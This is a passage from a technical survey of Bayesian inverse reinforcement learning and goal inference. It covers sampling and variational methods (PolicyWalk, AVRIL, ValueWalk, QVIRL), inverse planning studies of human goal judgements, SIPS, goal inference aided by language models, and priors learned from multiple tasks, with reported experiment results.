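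The experiments used random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One simulated expert learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, while the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk with a uniform prior came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. This advantage was partly to be expected because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert, and neither expert was optimal. On a 16-state problem, the researchers also compared samples from the posterior with the rewards that had actually produced the same trajectory, and the two scatter plots looked very similar.

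A second test used adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has a key or whether a door is locked. States that differ in one fact are neighbours and often have similar rewards. For example, a locked door stops mattering once the agent has the treasure. The Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors. This supports using knowledge about which states resemble each other, at least when that knowledge is correct, as it was in these games.

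### When the average contradicts the expert

In 2011, Choi and Kim objected in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the posterior mean averages over many reward functions that do not fit the behaviour, and may not fit it either. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between. The best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner sees the best action in every state and has to estimate only the first and last rewards, each between 0 and 1.

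The posterior mean recommends the wrong action in the first state even though the prior is centred on the true values. With a uniform prior, it recommends the wrong action in the first two states. The MAP estimate gives the right policy with either prior. The posterior mean errs because the true first and last rewards each lie at or near an edge of the permitted range, so averaging pulls the first one up and the last one down. If a blocked move at either end leaves the agent where it is, moving right from the first state is best only when the last reward is at least 3.9 times the first.

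This result is consistent with the averaging theorem. Ng and Russell's conditions for a policy to be optimal are linear, so the average of several rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them. The mean can therefore contradict the expert only if the posterior gives weight to rewards under which the expert made a mistake. The noisily rational model gives weight to such rewards by design. If the model and its β are right, the expert may well have erred, and the theorem shows that following the average loses less in expectation than following the MAP estimate. In the chain, however, every recorded action was optimal, and a higher β would have moved the mean towards rewards under which those actions are optimal.

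Choi and Kim address this by searching directly for the MAP estimate. They prove that the optimal Q-values have a gradient with respect to the rewards almost everywhere, so a program can repeatedly adjust the rewards to raise the posterior, though it may stop at a local maximum. They also show that several earlier methods, including maximum entropy IRL and maximum margin planning, amount to MAP estimation with different priors and likelihoods.

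Choi and Kim compared the MAP and mean estimates on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 squares, with ten trajectories of 50 steps. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the true weights, the MAP policies lost between 0.16 and 0.77 in value, and the mean policies lost between 0.50 and 2.21. With the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four comparisons and lost less value in one, although they describe MAP as consistently better.

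If the prior and the expert model were right and the sampling were perfect, the mean could not do worse on average. Its losses must therefore come from a mismatch between the expert and the model, a random walk that was too short, or chance.

The drawback of averaging was clearer in a simplified car race. An expert who preferred high speed finished in 20.4 steps, compared with 24.8 for the MAP policy and 33.0 for the policy based on the mean reward. The true ratio of the expert's weight on high speed to the weight on finishing was 0.10. Both estimates of this ratio were far too high, at 0.29 for MAP and 0.33 for the mean, and Choi and Kim attribute the difference between the two policies to the mean's larger ratio. Both estimates worked for a slower expert. MAP estimation is attractive when the demonstrations are nearly flawless or computing time is short. But it discards the spread of the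 posterior, and Ramachandran and Amir had already warned that the highest peak in a distribution with several peaks may not represent the rest.

### The cost of planning for every candidate

Choi and Kim report no results for the posterior mean on their largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 unknown weights. The posterior mean is hard to compute because the random walk proposes rewards, but the likelihood depends on Q-values. Scoring each candidate reward function therefore requires solving a complete planning problem to find out how an expert with those rewards would behave. PolicyWalk's shortcuts help only when the states fit in a table. For larger problems, planning means training a neural network, which can take hours, and the walk may need thousands of candidates.

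One line of work keeps the 2007 likelihood but speeds up the sampling. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for example, runs the inference for several experts in parallel. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) replaces sampling with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In its method, AVRIL, one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second learns a single set of Q-values that predict the expert's actions. A penalty requires the rewards implied by the Q-values to be probable under the first network's distribution. Both networks train at the same time, so AVRIL doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function.

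Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, where nobody can experiment with treatments. It predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics at least as accurately as the other methods. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. In a small grid world, the reward was most uncertain where the expert had not been. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) extends the method to language models.

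AVRIL's weakness is that it ties the reward distribution to a single set of Q-values. Many reward functions are plausible after a few demonstrations, and each has its own Q-values, so the distribution comes out too narrow. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the step "theoretically suspect". Bajgar and colleagues later found that the width of AVRIL's distribution depends heavily on λ, the strength of the penalty. They used a λ of 0.2 in a grid of nine squares. Raising it to 0.5 removed almost all uncertainty from eight squares, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

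Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid Q-values by using data from earlier tasks whose reward functions are known. To score a candidate R, their method looks at training experts with similar reward functions and checks how often they were in similar states and took similar actions:

P(s, a | R) ≈ Σ K(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) K′(R; Rⱼ) / Σ K′(R; Rⱼ)

The sums run over the training examples j. K and K′ are kernels, functions whose values shrink as two items become less alike. This method, kernel density estimation, replaces a planning problem with a weighted count. It differs from using earlier tasks to learn a prior. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that produce the same behaviour as the true one, if the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards well enough.

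The experiments were far from meeting that condition. On a grid of four squares, with training data for two reward functions, KD-BIRL gave a posterior more tightly concentrated on the truth than PolicyWalk's or AVRIL's. With 25 squares and three training reward functions, its estimate sent the agent to the correct corner but was wrong about some other squares. A simulation of sepsis treatment used four training tasks and three features compressed from 46 measurements. With fewer than 1,000 observed steps from the new task, KD-BIRL lost less value than AVRIL or about the same amount. The data needed for kernel estimates grows rapidly with the number of unknown rewards, so good features matter a great deal. The posterior's width also depends partly on the chosen kernels, so a tight posterior is not necessarily a good one.

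### From Q-values back to rewards

The definition of a Q-value suggests another way around the planning problem. For the best policy, it reads

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. Going from R to Q* is hard because Q* appears on both sides, so a program has to apply the equation again and again until the values settle. If Q* is known, however, moving one term across gives the reward at once:

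R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

This is the inverse Bellman equation. In the warehouse, the slow route is worth 1 at the fork. Suppose the robot is two minutes from delivering once it is on the detour, so its best value there is 5 − 2 = 3. Ignoring discounting, the reward for turning onto the detour must be 1 − 3 = −2, the penalty for the first two minutes. With a discount factor below 1, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal Q-values and vice versa, so a learner can work with either.

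*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a sampler, ValueWalk, on this equation. It proposes Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood, then converts them to rewards and computes the probability of those rewards under the prior. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, although leaving it out made little difference in practice. Each step is now simple enough to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. The table gives the seconds needed per effectively independent sample.

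| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| Original PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |

At 144 states, better moves account for a factor of about 13, and working with Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. The researchers compared the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk on the nine-state grid and found that they matched.

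That grid also shows why a learner should keep the whole joint distribution. The expert heads for a goal square with a true reward of 10, where the trip ends. The posterior for this square includes mildly negative rewards, because the expert might be going there to escape something worse. The goal's reward can be negative only if other squares' rewards are negative too, and separate estimates for each square would lose that connection.

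ValueWalk also handles continuous states. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), it reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. But it took 2 to 19 hours of computing time, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

### Q-based Variational IRL

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their method, QVIRL, uses variational inference as AVRIL does, but applies it to the Q-values and keeps their uncertainty. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Q-values with similar embeddings are highly correlated. These correlations are essential because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choices unchanged, so the data determine the differences between those Q-values much better than their overall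 level.

The method then needs two approximations. The inverse Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL takes the maximum two actions at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian that has about the same mean and variance, a technique Charles Clark published in 1961. The likelihood also has to average the noisily rational formula over uncertain Q-values, which QVIRL approximates by shrinking each difference in Q-value according to how uncertain it is. If β is 2 and the slow route's Q-value is higher by exactly 1, the probability of a slow trip is 0.88. If that difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability drops to 0.79.

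Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. Where possible, the researchers also supply the learner's own trajectories, so that rewards in places the expert never visited stay tied to the prior. For Lunar Lander, the highway simulator and the Atari games, the prior is a Gaussian process, which makes similar rewards likely for similar continuous states, as the Ising prior does for neighbouring squares. For Atari, the researchers measure similarity by comparing images and their motion from frame to frame, and they set the weights of these comparisons by hand for each game.

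The most informative test used 100 random grids of 64 squares. The learner was given five demonstrations of five steps each, so the demonstrations missed at least 39 squares. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the exact posterior as a reference. The first column of the table below gives the share of squares whose true reward fell inside the method's 90% interval. This share should be close to 90%. The second column measures how far each posterior was from ValueWalk's. The last two give the return under the true reward, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The risk-averse policy is chosen to maximize the average return over the worst tenth of cases.

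| Method | Inside 90% interval | Distance from reference | Policy for the mean reward | Risk-averse policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 0 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 0.49 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 1.70 | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though the researchers tuned λ in its favour and gave it a model of the environment, which the original version lacks. Much of the criticism of AVRIL comes from Bajgar's group, whose paper *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found its uncertainty unreliable for choosing new demonstrations. But Mandyam and colleagues also found its posterior too spread out in some squares of their smallest grid, so AVRIL can apparently be underconfident as well as overconfident.

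QVIRL's 90.1% is weak evidence for the method. The learner had the correct β and the same prior from which the researchers had drawn the rewards, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have been right about 90% of the time. The better evidence is that QVIRL stayed close to the exact posterior and that its policies scored almost as well as ValueWalk's. Its estimate of the worst cases was less accurate. Planning for risk raised QVIRL's score on the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its average return under the whole posterior from 106.4 to 89.6.

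In Lunar Lander and a highway driving simulator, QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns one set of Q-values. QVIRL's results also varied less between runs. The advantage disappeared with more data, and all the methods reached expert level given 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway simulator.

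The Atari test was the first to train Bayesian IRL directly on screen images. Each method received 20 demonstrations per game.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL scored about as well as IQ-Learn and also produced a distribution over rewards. It gave much higher probability than the other methods did to expert actions in recordings not used for training. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which averaged over QVIRL's uncertainty but used single estimates for the other methods. No exact sampler can handle problems of this size, so nobody has checked whether the posterior is calibrated on Atari as it was on the grids. Computing time was modest, at 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the smaller tasks and about seven hours on a graphics card for Space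 Invaders.

In all of these main results, QVIRL used the β that had generated the demonstrations, which a learner watching a person would not have. In a separate test on grids, Bajgar and colleagues trained it with four values of β for each of four kinds of expert, from nearly random to optimal. With a single demonstration, QVIRL did best when β was set for a less reliable expert than the real one. With more demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, but slightly underestimating the expert's reliability still did less harm than overestimating it.

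## Inferring which of several known goals an agent pursues (2009 onward)

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that onlookers can infer a person's goal from little evidence because they have a rough idea of how sensible people plan and work backwards from the actions to the goal. They call this inverse planning. For example, if a woman walking down a street pauses, turns and runs back the way she came, an onlooker might infer that she changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is off to her next errand. The same three researchers had published a first version of the framework as *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). The 2009 paper compares several versions with people's judgements.

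The calculation applies Bayes' rule to a list of contexts, which here are the agent's possible goals. The agent moves through a maze of 17 by 9 squares containing objects marked A, B and C. It loses 1 point for every move, or 1.4 if the move is diagonal, until it reaches its goal. Each goal therefore has its own known reward function, and the best policy for it is the shortest route there. The agent is noisily rational, so it mostly follows that route.

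### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through the maze. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the three objects. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers thought object B was a much less likely goal than when the dot made the same moves around a solid wall, because the gap offered a shorter way to B that the dot had not taken.

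Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal, so any detour must be a mistake. In the second, the agent may change its goal after any move. In the third, it may stop somewhere on the way, such as at the woman's letterbox. The fourth is a simple rule that uses only the latest move and picks the object it points towards as the goal.

The changing-goal model gives older evidence less weight. Suppose the onlooker is 90% sure that the goal is A, and after each move there is a 25% chance that the agent picks a goal afresh from the three. Before the next move, the probability of A falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.76. A few moves in a new direction can therefore outweigh the earlier evidence. If the chance of a fresh pick is 100%, only the latest move counts, and the model reduces to the simple rule.

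In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the dot was pursuing at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete trips and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
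| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal and stop-on-the-way models did badly at judging goals in hindsight because they must give the same answer for every point on a path. The stop-on-the-way model did best in the third experiment, where some dots made a detour through the same square from different starting points. A planned stop has a lower prior than a simple trip, but it makes such a detour far more probable, and the evidence for a stop grows with each trip and with the length of the detour. The changing-goal model can explain the detours only as changes of mind, so it predicts more of those instead of another visit to the same square.

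These correlations are high, but Baker and colleagues fitted the parameters separately to each experiment. For the changing-goal model, the best-fitting β dropped from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, and the best-fitting chance of a new goal rose from 25% to 65%. They suggest the instructions were partly responsible, since in the second experiment they told people that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. No single prior over goals fitted all three experiments, so anyone building a robot on this model still has to decide which kind of goal to expect. The simple rule also came within 0.01 of the best model in the first experiment. It failed mainly where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

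The benchmark was also human judgment, so a robot that matched it perfectly would guess goals as well as people do and make the same mistakes.

### Helping and hindering

A goal can also concern someone else's goal. In the same year, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, gave a large agent a reward that depends on the reward of a small one:

reward of the large agent = ρ × expected reward of the small agent − cost of the large agent's own move

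The large agent helps the small one if ρ is positive and hinders it if ρ is negative. The onlooker infers both agents' goals at once, without needing to know in advance what the small one wants.

Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios in which the large agent could push the small one or move a boulder. The model's inferences correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, against 0.67 and 0.66 for a statistical model based on ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance. The cue-based model did slightly better on the simple goals of reaching a flower or a tree. This makes sense because moving towards a tree always looks much the same, whereas an agent can help by pushing another forward, clearing a boulder or stepping aside. These actions look quite different and are alike only in improving the other agent's prospects.

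*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, separates an agent's intention from the result of its actions. In the first experiment, inverse planning matched people's judgements of intention with a correlation of 0.93. In one scenario, a large agent pushed a small one a step towards a flower and then went off to a tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way because the small agent was about to reach the flower anyway and the push took effort. Intending to help is also different from actually helping. A child who means to help with the shopping may slow it down, so judging whether the child helped requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

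### Context inference as a special case of Bayesian IRL

In the maze experiments the learner knows what each goal rewards and is unsure only which goal applies. Suppose, more generally, that every context c has a known reward function R_c, and that these functions are all different. This amounts to a prior over reward functions:

P(R) = P(c) if R = R_c for some context c on the list, and 0 for every other reward function

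Bayesian IRL multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the demonstrations. A reward function that has prior probability 0 also has posterior probability 0, so the posterior covers only the listed reward functions and gives each the same probability as its context. Context inference is therefore Bayesian IRL with a prior that gives nonzero probability to only a few reward functions.

| Method | Known in advance | Unknown | Returned |
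|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | How the environment works | The reward function | One reward function |
| Bayesian IRL | The same, plus a prior over reward functions and a model of the expert's errors | The reward function | A probability distribution over reward functions |
| Context inference | The same, but with a list of contexts, a reward function for each and a prior over the list | Which context applied | A probability for each context |

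(In the warehouse of Rustagi and colleagues, the unknown is a whole table of contexts, one for each state.)

The restriction greatly reduces the learner's work. A grid of 64 squares has 64 unknown rewards, but with three contexts the learner has only two independent probabilities to estimate. It also has only three planning problems to solve, and can solve them before seeing any demonstrations.

One informative action can then be strong evidence about which goal the agent is pursuing. In the warehouse example, the slow route is 1 point worse than the other route in normal operation and 1 point better in a caution zone. If the two contexts are equally likely beforehand and β is 2, one slow trip makes a caution zone 88% probable. A learner without the list that instead started with a flat prior over every difference between −1 and 1 would assign only a 72% probability to the slow route being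 better after the same trip, and the size of the difference would still be uncertain. With the list, the first learner can also infer what a caution zone implies at forks the operator never reached, provided that the same context applies there.

The drawback is that someone must supply the rewards and the list of goals, which may leave out the true one. Errors in the rewards are easier to overlook. Suppose a programmer writes the rewards for caution zones on twice the scale used for normal operation. The best route in each context stays the same, but the formula now treats the operator as more reliable in caution zones, so a fast trip becomes much stronger evidence against a caution zone. Starting from even odds, one slow trip and one fast trip should cancel out, but with the mismatched scales they lower the probability of a caution zone to 0.14.

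### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

A noisily rational agent knows the value of every action but occasionally picks the wrong one. People more often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. For example, a maze might have a blue gem behind locked doors, with keys that each work only once. Someone who clearly wants the gem can still plan badly, using a key on the nearest door and getting closer, then discovering that the next door needs a key they can no longer reach.

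Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore put the randomness into the planning. Their agent searches ahead through a limited, random number of states, averaging 38 with their main settings. The search favours states that seem close to the goal, with some noise. The agent then heads for a promising state and searches again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

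An observer can't see these partial plans, and there are far too many to list. The method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.

1. Draw the initial guesses from the prior over goals. The main tests used ten per goal.
2. When the agent makes a move, check whether each guess's plan already covers the present moment. If it does, keep the plan. If not, run another short search towards that guess's goal and add the result to the plan.
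3. Multiply each guess's weight by the probability of the new observation under its plan.
4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weakest.

The total weight of the guesses that share a goal gives that goal's probability. Step 2 saves computation because the observer never has to work out a complete plan for any goal in advance. An optional step brings back discarded goals or revises a plan from the point where it went wrong, but the main results did not need it.

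In one test an agent picked up a key, set off, and then turned back for a second key that only the blue gem required. Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow gem, because it models the agent as noisily rational, and such an agent may undo its own moves by accident. SIPS switched to the blue gem, as human observers did. Over ten such paths, the average judgement of eight people correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL.

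The Bayesian IRL in these comparisons is the special case just described, with a reward for reaching the goal and equal priors. The researchers ran one version that had to plan without knowing where the agent would go, and another that received the agent's path in advance. Having the path in advance is impossible in real use, but it guarantees that the planning covers the relevant states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was halfway along its path, and each method's average computing time per step.

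| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, path known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Network intrusion, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on the gems and intrusion tasks because its planning calculation had not converged. The intrusion task has about 10³⁰ states. On the taxi task, which has only 125 states, SIPS was slower than Bayesian IRL.

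Comparing SIPS with the version that knew the path is the better test of whether SIPS models the agent more accurately, and the evidence is mixed. Three quarters of the way along the path, that version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four tasks, even though the imperfect paths came from SIPS's own model of the agent. SIPS's clearest advantage is therefore that it can run on large problems without being told the path.

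SIPS also gave the right answer a much higher probability. Halfway through the spelling task, it typically gave the true word a probability of 0.83, against 0.29 for Bayesian IRL with the path known. Part of this gap probably comes from the settings. With a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a β of 1, an agent ten steps from its goal is only 4% more likely to step towards it than to waste a move. Such an agent acts almost at random, so its actions are weak evidence of its goal. At a β of 50, which the researchers used for simulated agents in another test, the agent would be about seven times as likely to step towards the goal as to waste a move.

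They also tested SIPS on paths from five people rather than from a programmed planner. Three quarters of the way along each path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases with the gems and 73% with the blocks.

### Goals that nobody listed

Later work added other kinds of evidence. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) uses a spoken instruction as well as actions to weight each possible goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues use the same idea in an assistant that follows ambiguous instructions by also watching what the person does. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) works from a single snapshot of the scene, without recorded actions.

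The fixed list of goals was a harder limitation. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which one person stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Checking them all is slow, and people clearly don't do it.

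The method uses letter statistics to suggest words and inverse planning to test them. If the blocks show "ink", it suggests "pink" as a likely completion. If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because someone spelling it would not cover the letter they need next. Letter statistics alone would still favour "pink". The method also divides each new word's weight by the probability of suggesting it, so a word does not gain weight just because it is likely to be suggested.

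The researchers compared the method's guesses with those of 100 people. The overlap was 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 means identical. Checking every word scored 0.31, letter statistics alone scored 0.30 to 0.32, and one half of the participants matched the other half at 0.44. The differences are small, but the method matched people most closely when it kept only two guesses at a time, which suggests that people consider very few. For one way of suggesting words, with ten guesses at a time, adding inverse planning raised the average probability of the true word from 0.14 to 0.18, so even with planning, a few stacked blocks often leave many words possible.

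Letter statistics work only for words, so for kitchens and workshops researchers have turned to language models, which can suggest goals for almost any scene. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the example of Carol, who is booking a restaurant for Alice's birthday without knowing what Alice likes. A language model generates 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes, and Bayes' rule updates them as Alice chooses where to eat. The update matters when Alice has no real choice, because eating at the only restaurant in a small town is no evidence that she likes the food.

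*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the approach to robots that learn from one to three demonstrations. The hypotheses are short programs, such as one that puts the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. A model that handles images and text proposes the programs. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been if each program were the demonstrator's intention, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs. Specific programs also score higher, since a program that allowed almost any arrangement would fit every demonstration. The robot can run the winning program in a new room with different objects. Compared with systems that plan with the same kind of model but without this scoring, the method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three.

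Some systems revise their list of candidate goals. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a language model adds goals during a conversation and removes those that look unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. Removing unlikely goals saves computation. But a person may have an undesirable goal, and removing it makes the system assign too much probability to the harmless ones. It would be safer to keep such a goal on the list and refuse to help with it.

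Language models can also do the scoring. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps Bayes' rule but uses a language model to estimate how probable each action is under each goal. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) give a kitchen robot a language model that both proposes the dishes a person might be making and rates how well each fits the person's words and actions. When the ratings leave too much doubt, the robot asks a question, such as whether the sauce should be red or white. It made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions, but its probabilities are rougher than a true posterior. When it evaluates a possible question, it treats every answer as equally likely, so with three equally probable warm dishes and one cold one, it gives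 "warm" a chance of one half instead of three quarters.

Language models may score goals poorly without a planner when given only one or two observed actions. In one example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the model is given a list of possible block arrangements and one observed action, stacking block O on block R. It selects every arrangement on the grounds that the action could be a step towards many of them. A planner would have given a lower score to every arrangement that requires taking O off R again.

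## Priors and context variables learned from earlier tasks (2011 onward)

How much a learner can conclude from two slow trips depends heavily on its prior, which so far someone has had to supply by hand. But a warehouse that has been running for a year has recordings from many other floors, which are evidence of how common caution zones are. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) turned this idea into a method for inferring a prior over reward functions from demonstrations of many tasks.

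Suppose the recordings make it virtually certain that two of ten earlier floors were caution zones. If the learner began by treating every possible share of caution zones as equally likely, it now estimates the probability that the next floor is one as (2 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.25. One slow trip there raises this to 0.71. If none of the ten earlier floors had been a caution zone, the estimate would be 1/12, and one slow trip would raise it only to 0.40.

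### A shared prior over rewards

In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model, each task has its own reward function, and all the reward functions come from one distribution ψ. The learner doesn't know ψ, so it starts with a hyperprior η, which is a probability distribution over what ψ might be. It then applies Bayes' rule one level up:

P(ψ | D₁, …, D_N) ∝ η(ψ) × Π P(Dᵢ | ψ)

Here Dᵢ is the demonstration of task i, and P(Dᵢ | ψ) is its average probability over reward functions drawn from ψ. Every demonstration changes the learner's belief about ψ, and that belief acts as the prior for each task. The prior has a large effect when a task's demonstration is short and little effect when it is long. If the tasks are not much alike, the learner should infer a wide ψ, which gives the prior less influence. The same calculation applies when several experts with different preferences attempt one task.

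Experts can also differ in reliability, so each has its own rationality coefficient β, drawn from a distribution that the learner infers along with ψ. Since the learner can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from the experts' choices, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fix the scale by requiring each task's rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 across states. A state to avoid then has a reward near 0.

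To estimate the result, a program draws many candidates for ψ, draws a reward function and a β for every task from each candidate, and weights each set of draws by how probable it makes the demonstrations. This is easy to program but inefficient, because a long demonstration rules out nearly every random guess. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also found the softmax formula hard to justify, so they proposed a second model without it. This model infers the expert's policy directly from the recorded actions, calculates how much value that policy would lose under each candidate reward function, and gives more weight to reward functions with smaller losses. On a five-state chain with recordings of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the second model consistently did better than copying the expert, while the first converged slowly.

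Sharing helped when each task had little data. In one experiment, the researchers divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The first model's advantage over a learner that imitated the expert grew with the number of tasks. In another experiment, each of 20 randomly generated tasks came with a single demonstration of 50 steps. A version that assumed one reward function for all tasks produced better policies than the noisy demonstrators, and the version with a shared prior did clearly better still. As the number of tasks increased, the shared prior's advantage grew, while the single-reward version slowly got worse. However, the researchers had generated these tasks from a hierarchy of the same form as the learner's, so there was a shared prior to find.

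Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf mention another 2011 approach, by Monica Babeş and colleagues, that sorts demonstrations into a given number of clusters and infers one reward function for each. Researchers are still studying nonparametric priors, which let the number of clusters grow with the data, as in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the rewards of all the tasks from a few shared components. To identify a single reward function for each task, the method assumes that the average reward in each state under a fixed reference policy is known. The reward then depends linearly, apart from a constant, on the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities. If ten components describe a thousand tasks, a program can calculate ten component rewards and combine them, instead of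 calculating a thousand rewards separately. This shortcut gave the same or nearly the same rewards as the exact method.

### A starting point for new rewards

A hand-written or hierarchical prior is practical when a reward function is a short list of numbers. When it is a neural network that reads images, nobody can say which values of its many weights are plausible. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn a starting point for the weights. This is a form of meta-IRL, which uses demonstrations of many related tasks so that a new task needs very few. For each earlier task i, the program takes one or more steps of gradient descent from the shared starting weights θ:

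φᵢ = θ − α × gradient of Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ measures how improbable some of the task's demonstrations are under the maximum entropy model, and α is the step size. The program then adjusts θ so that the adapted weights φᵢ better explain other demonstrations of the same task. The starting point θ does not have to be a good reward function for any task, as long as a few steps from it lead to one.

Stopping after a few steps keeps the weights near θ, much as a Gaussian prior centred on θ would. Xu and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent only when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the weights, and that for deep networks the equivalence is a coarse approximation. The method also returns a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty.

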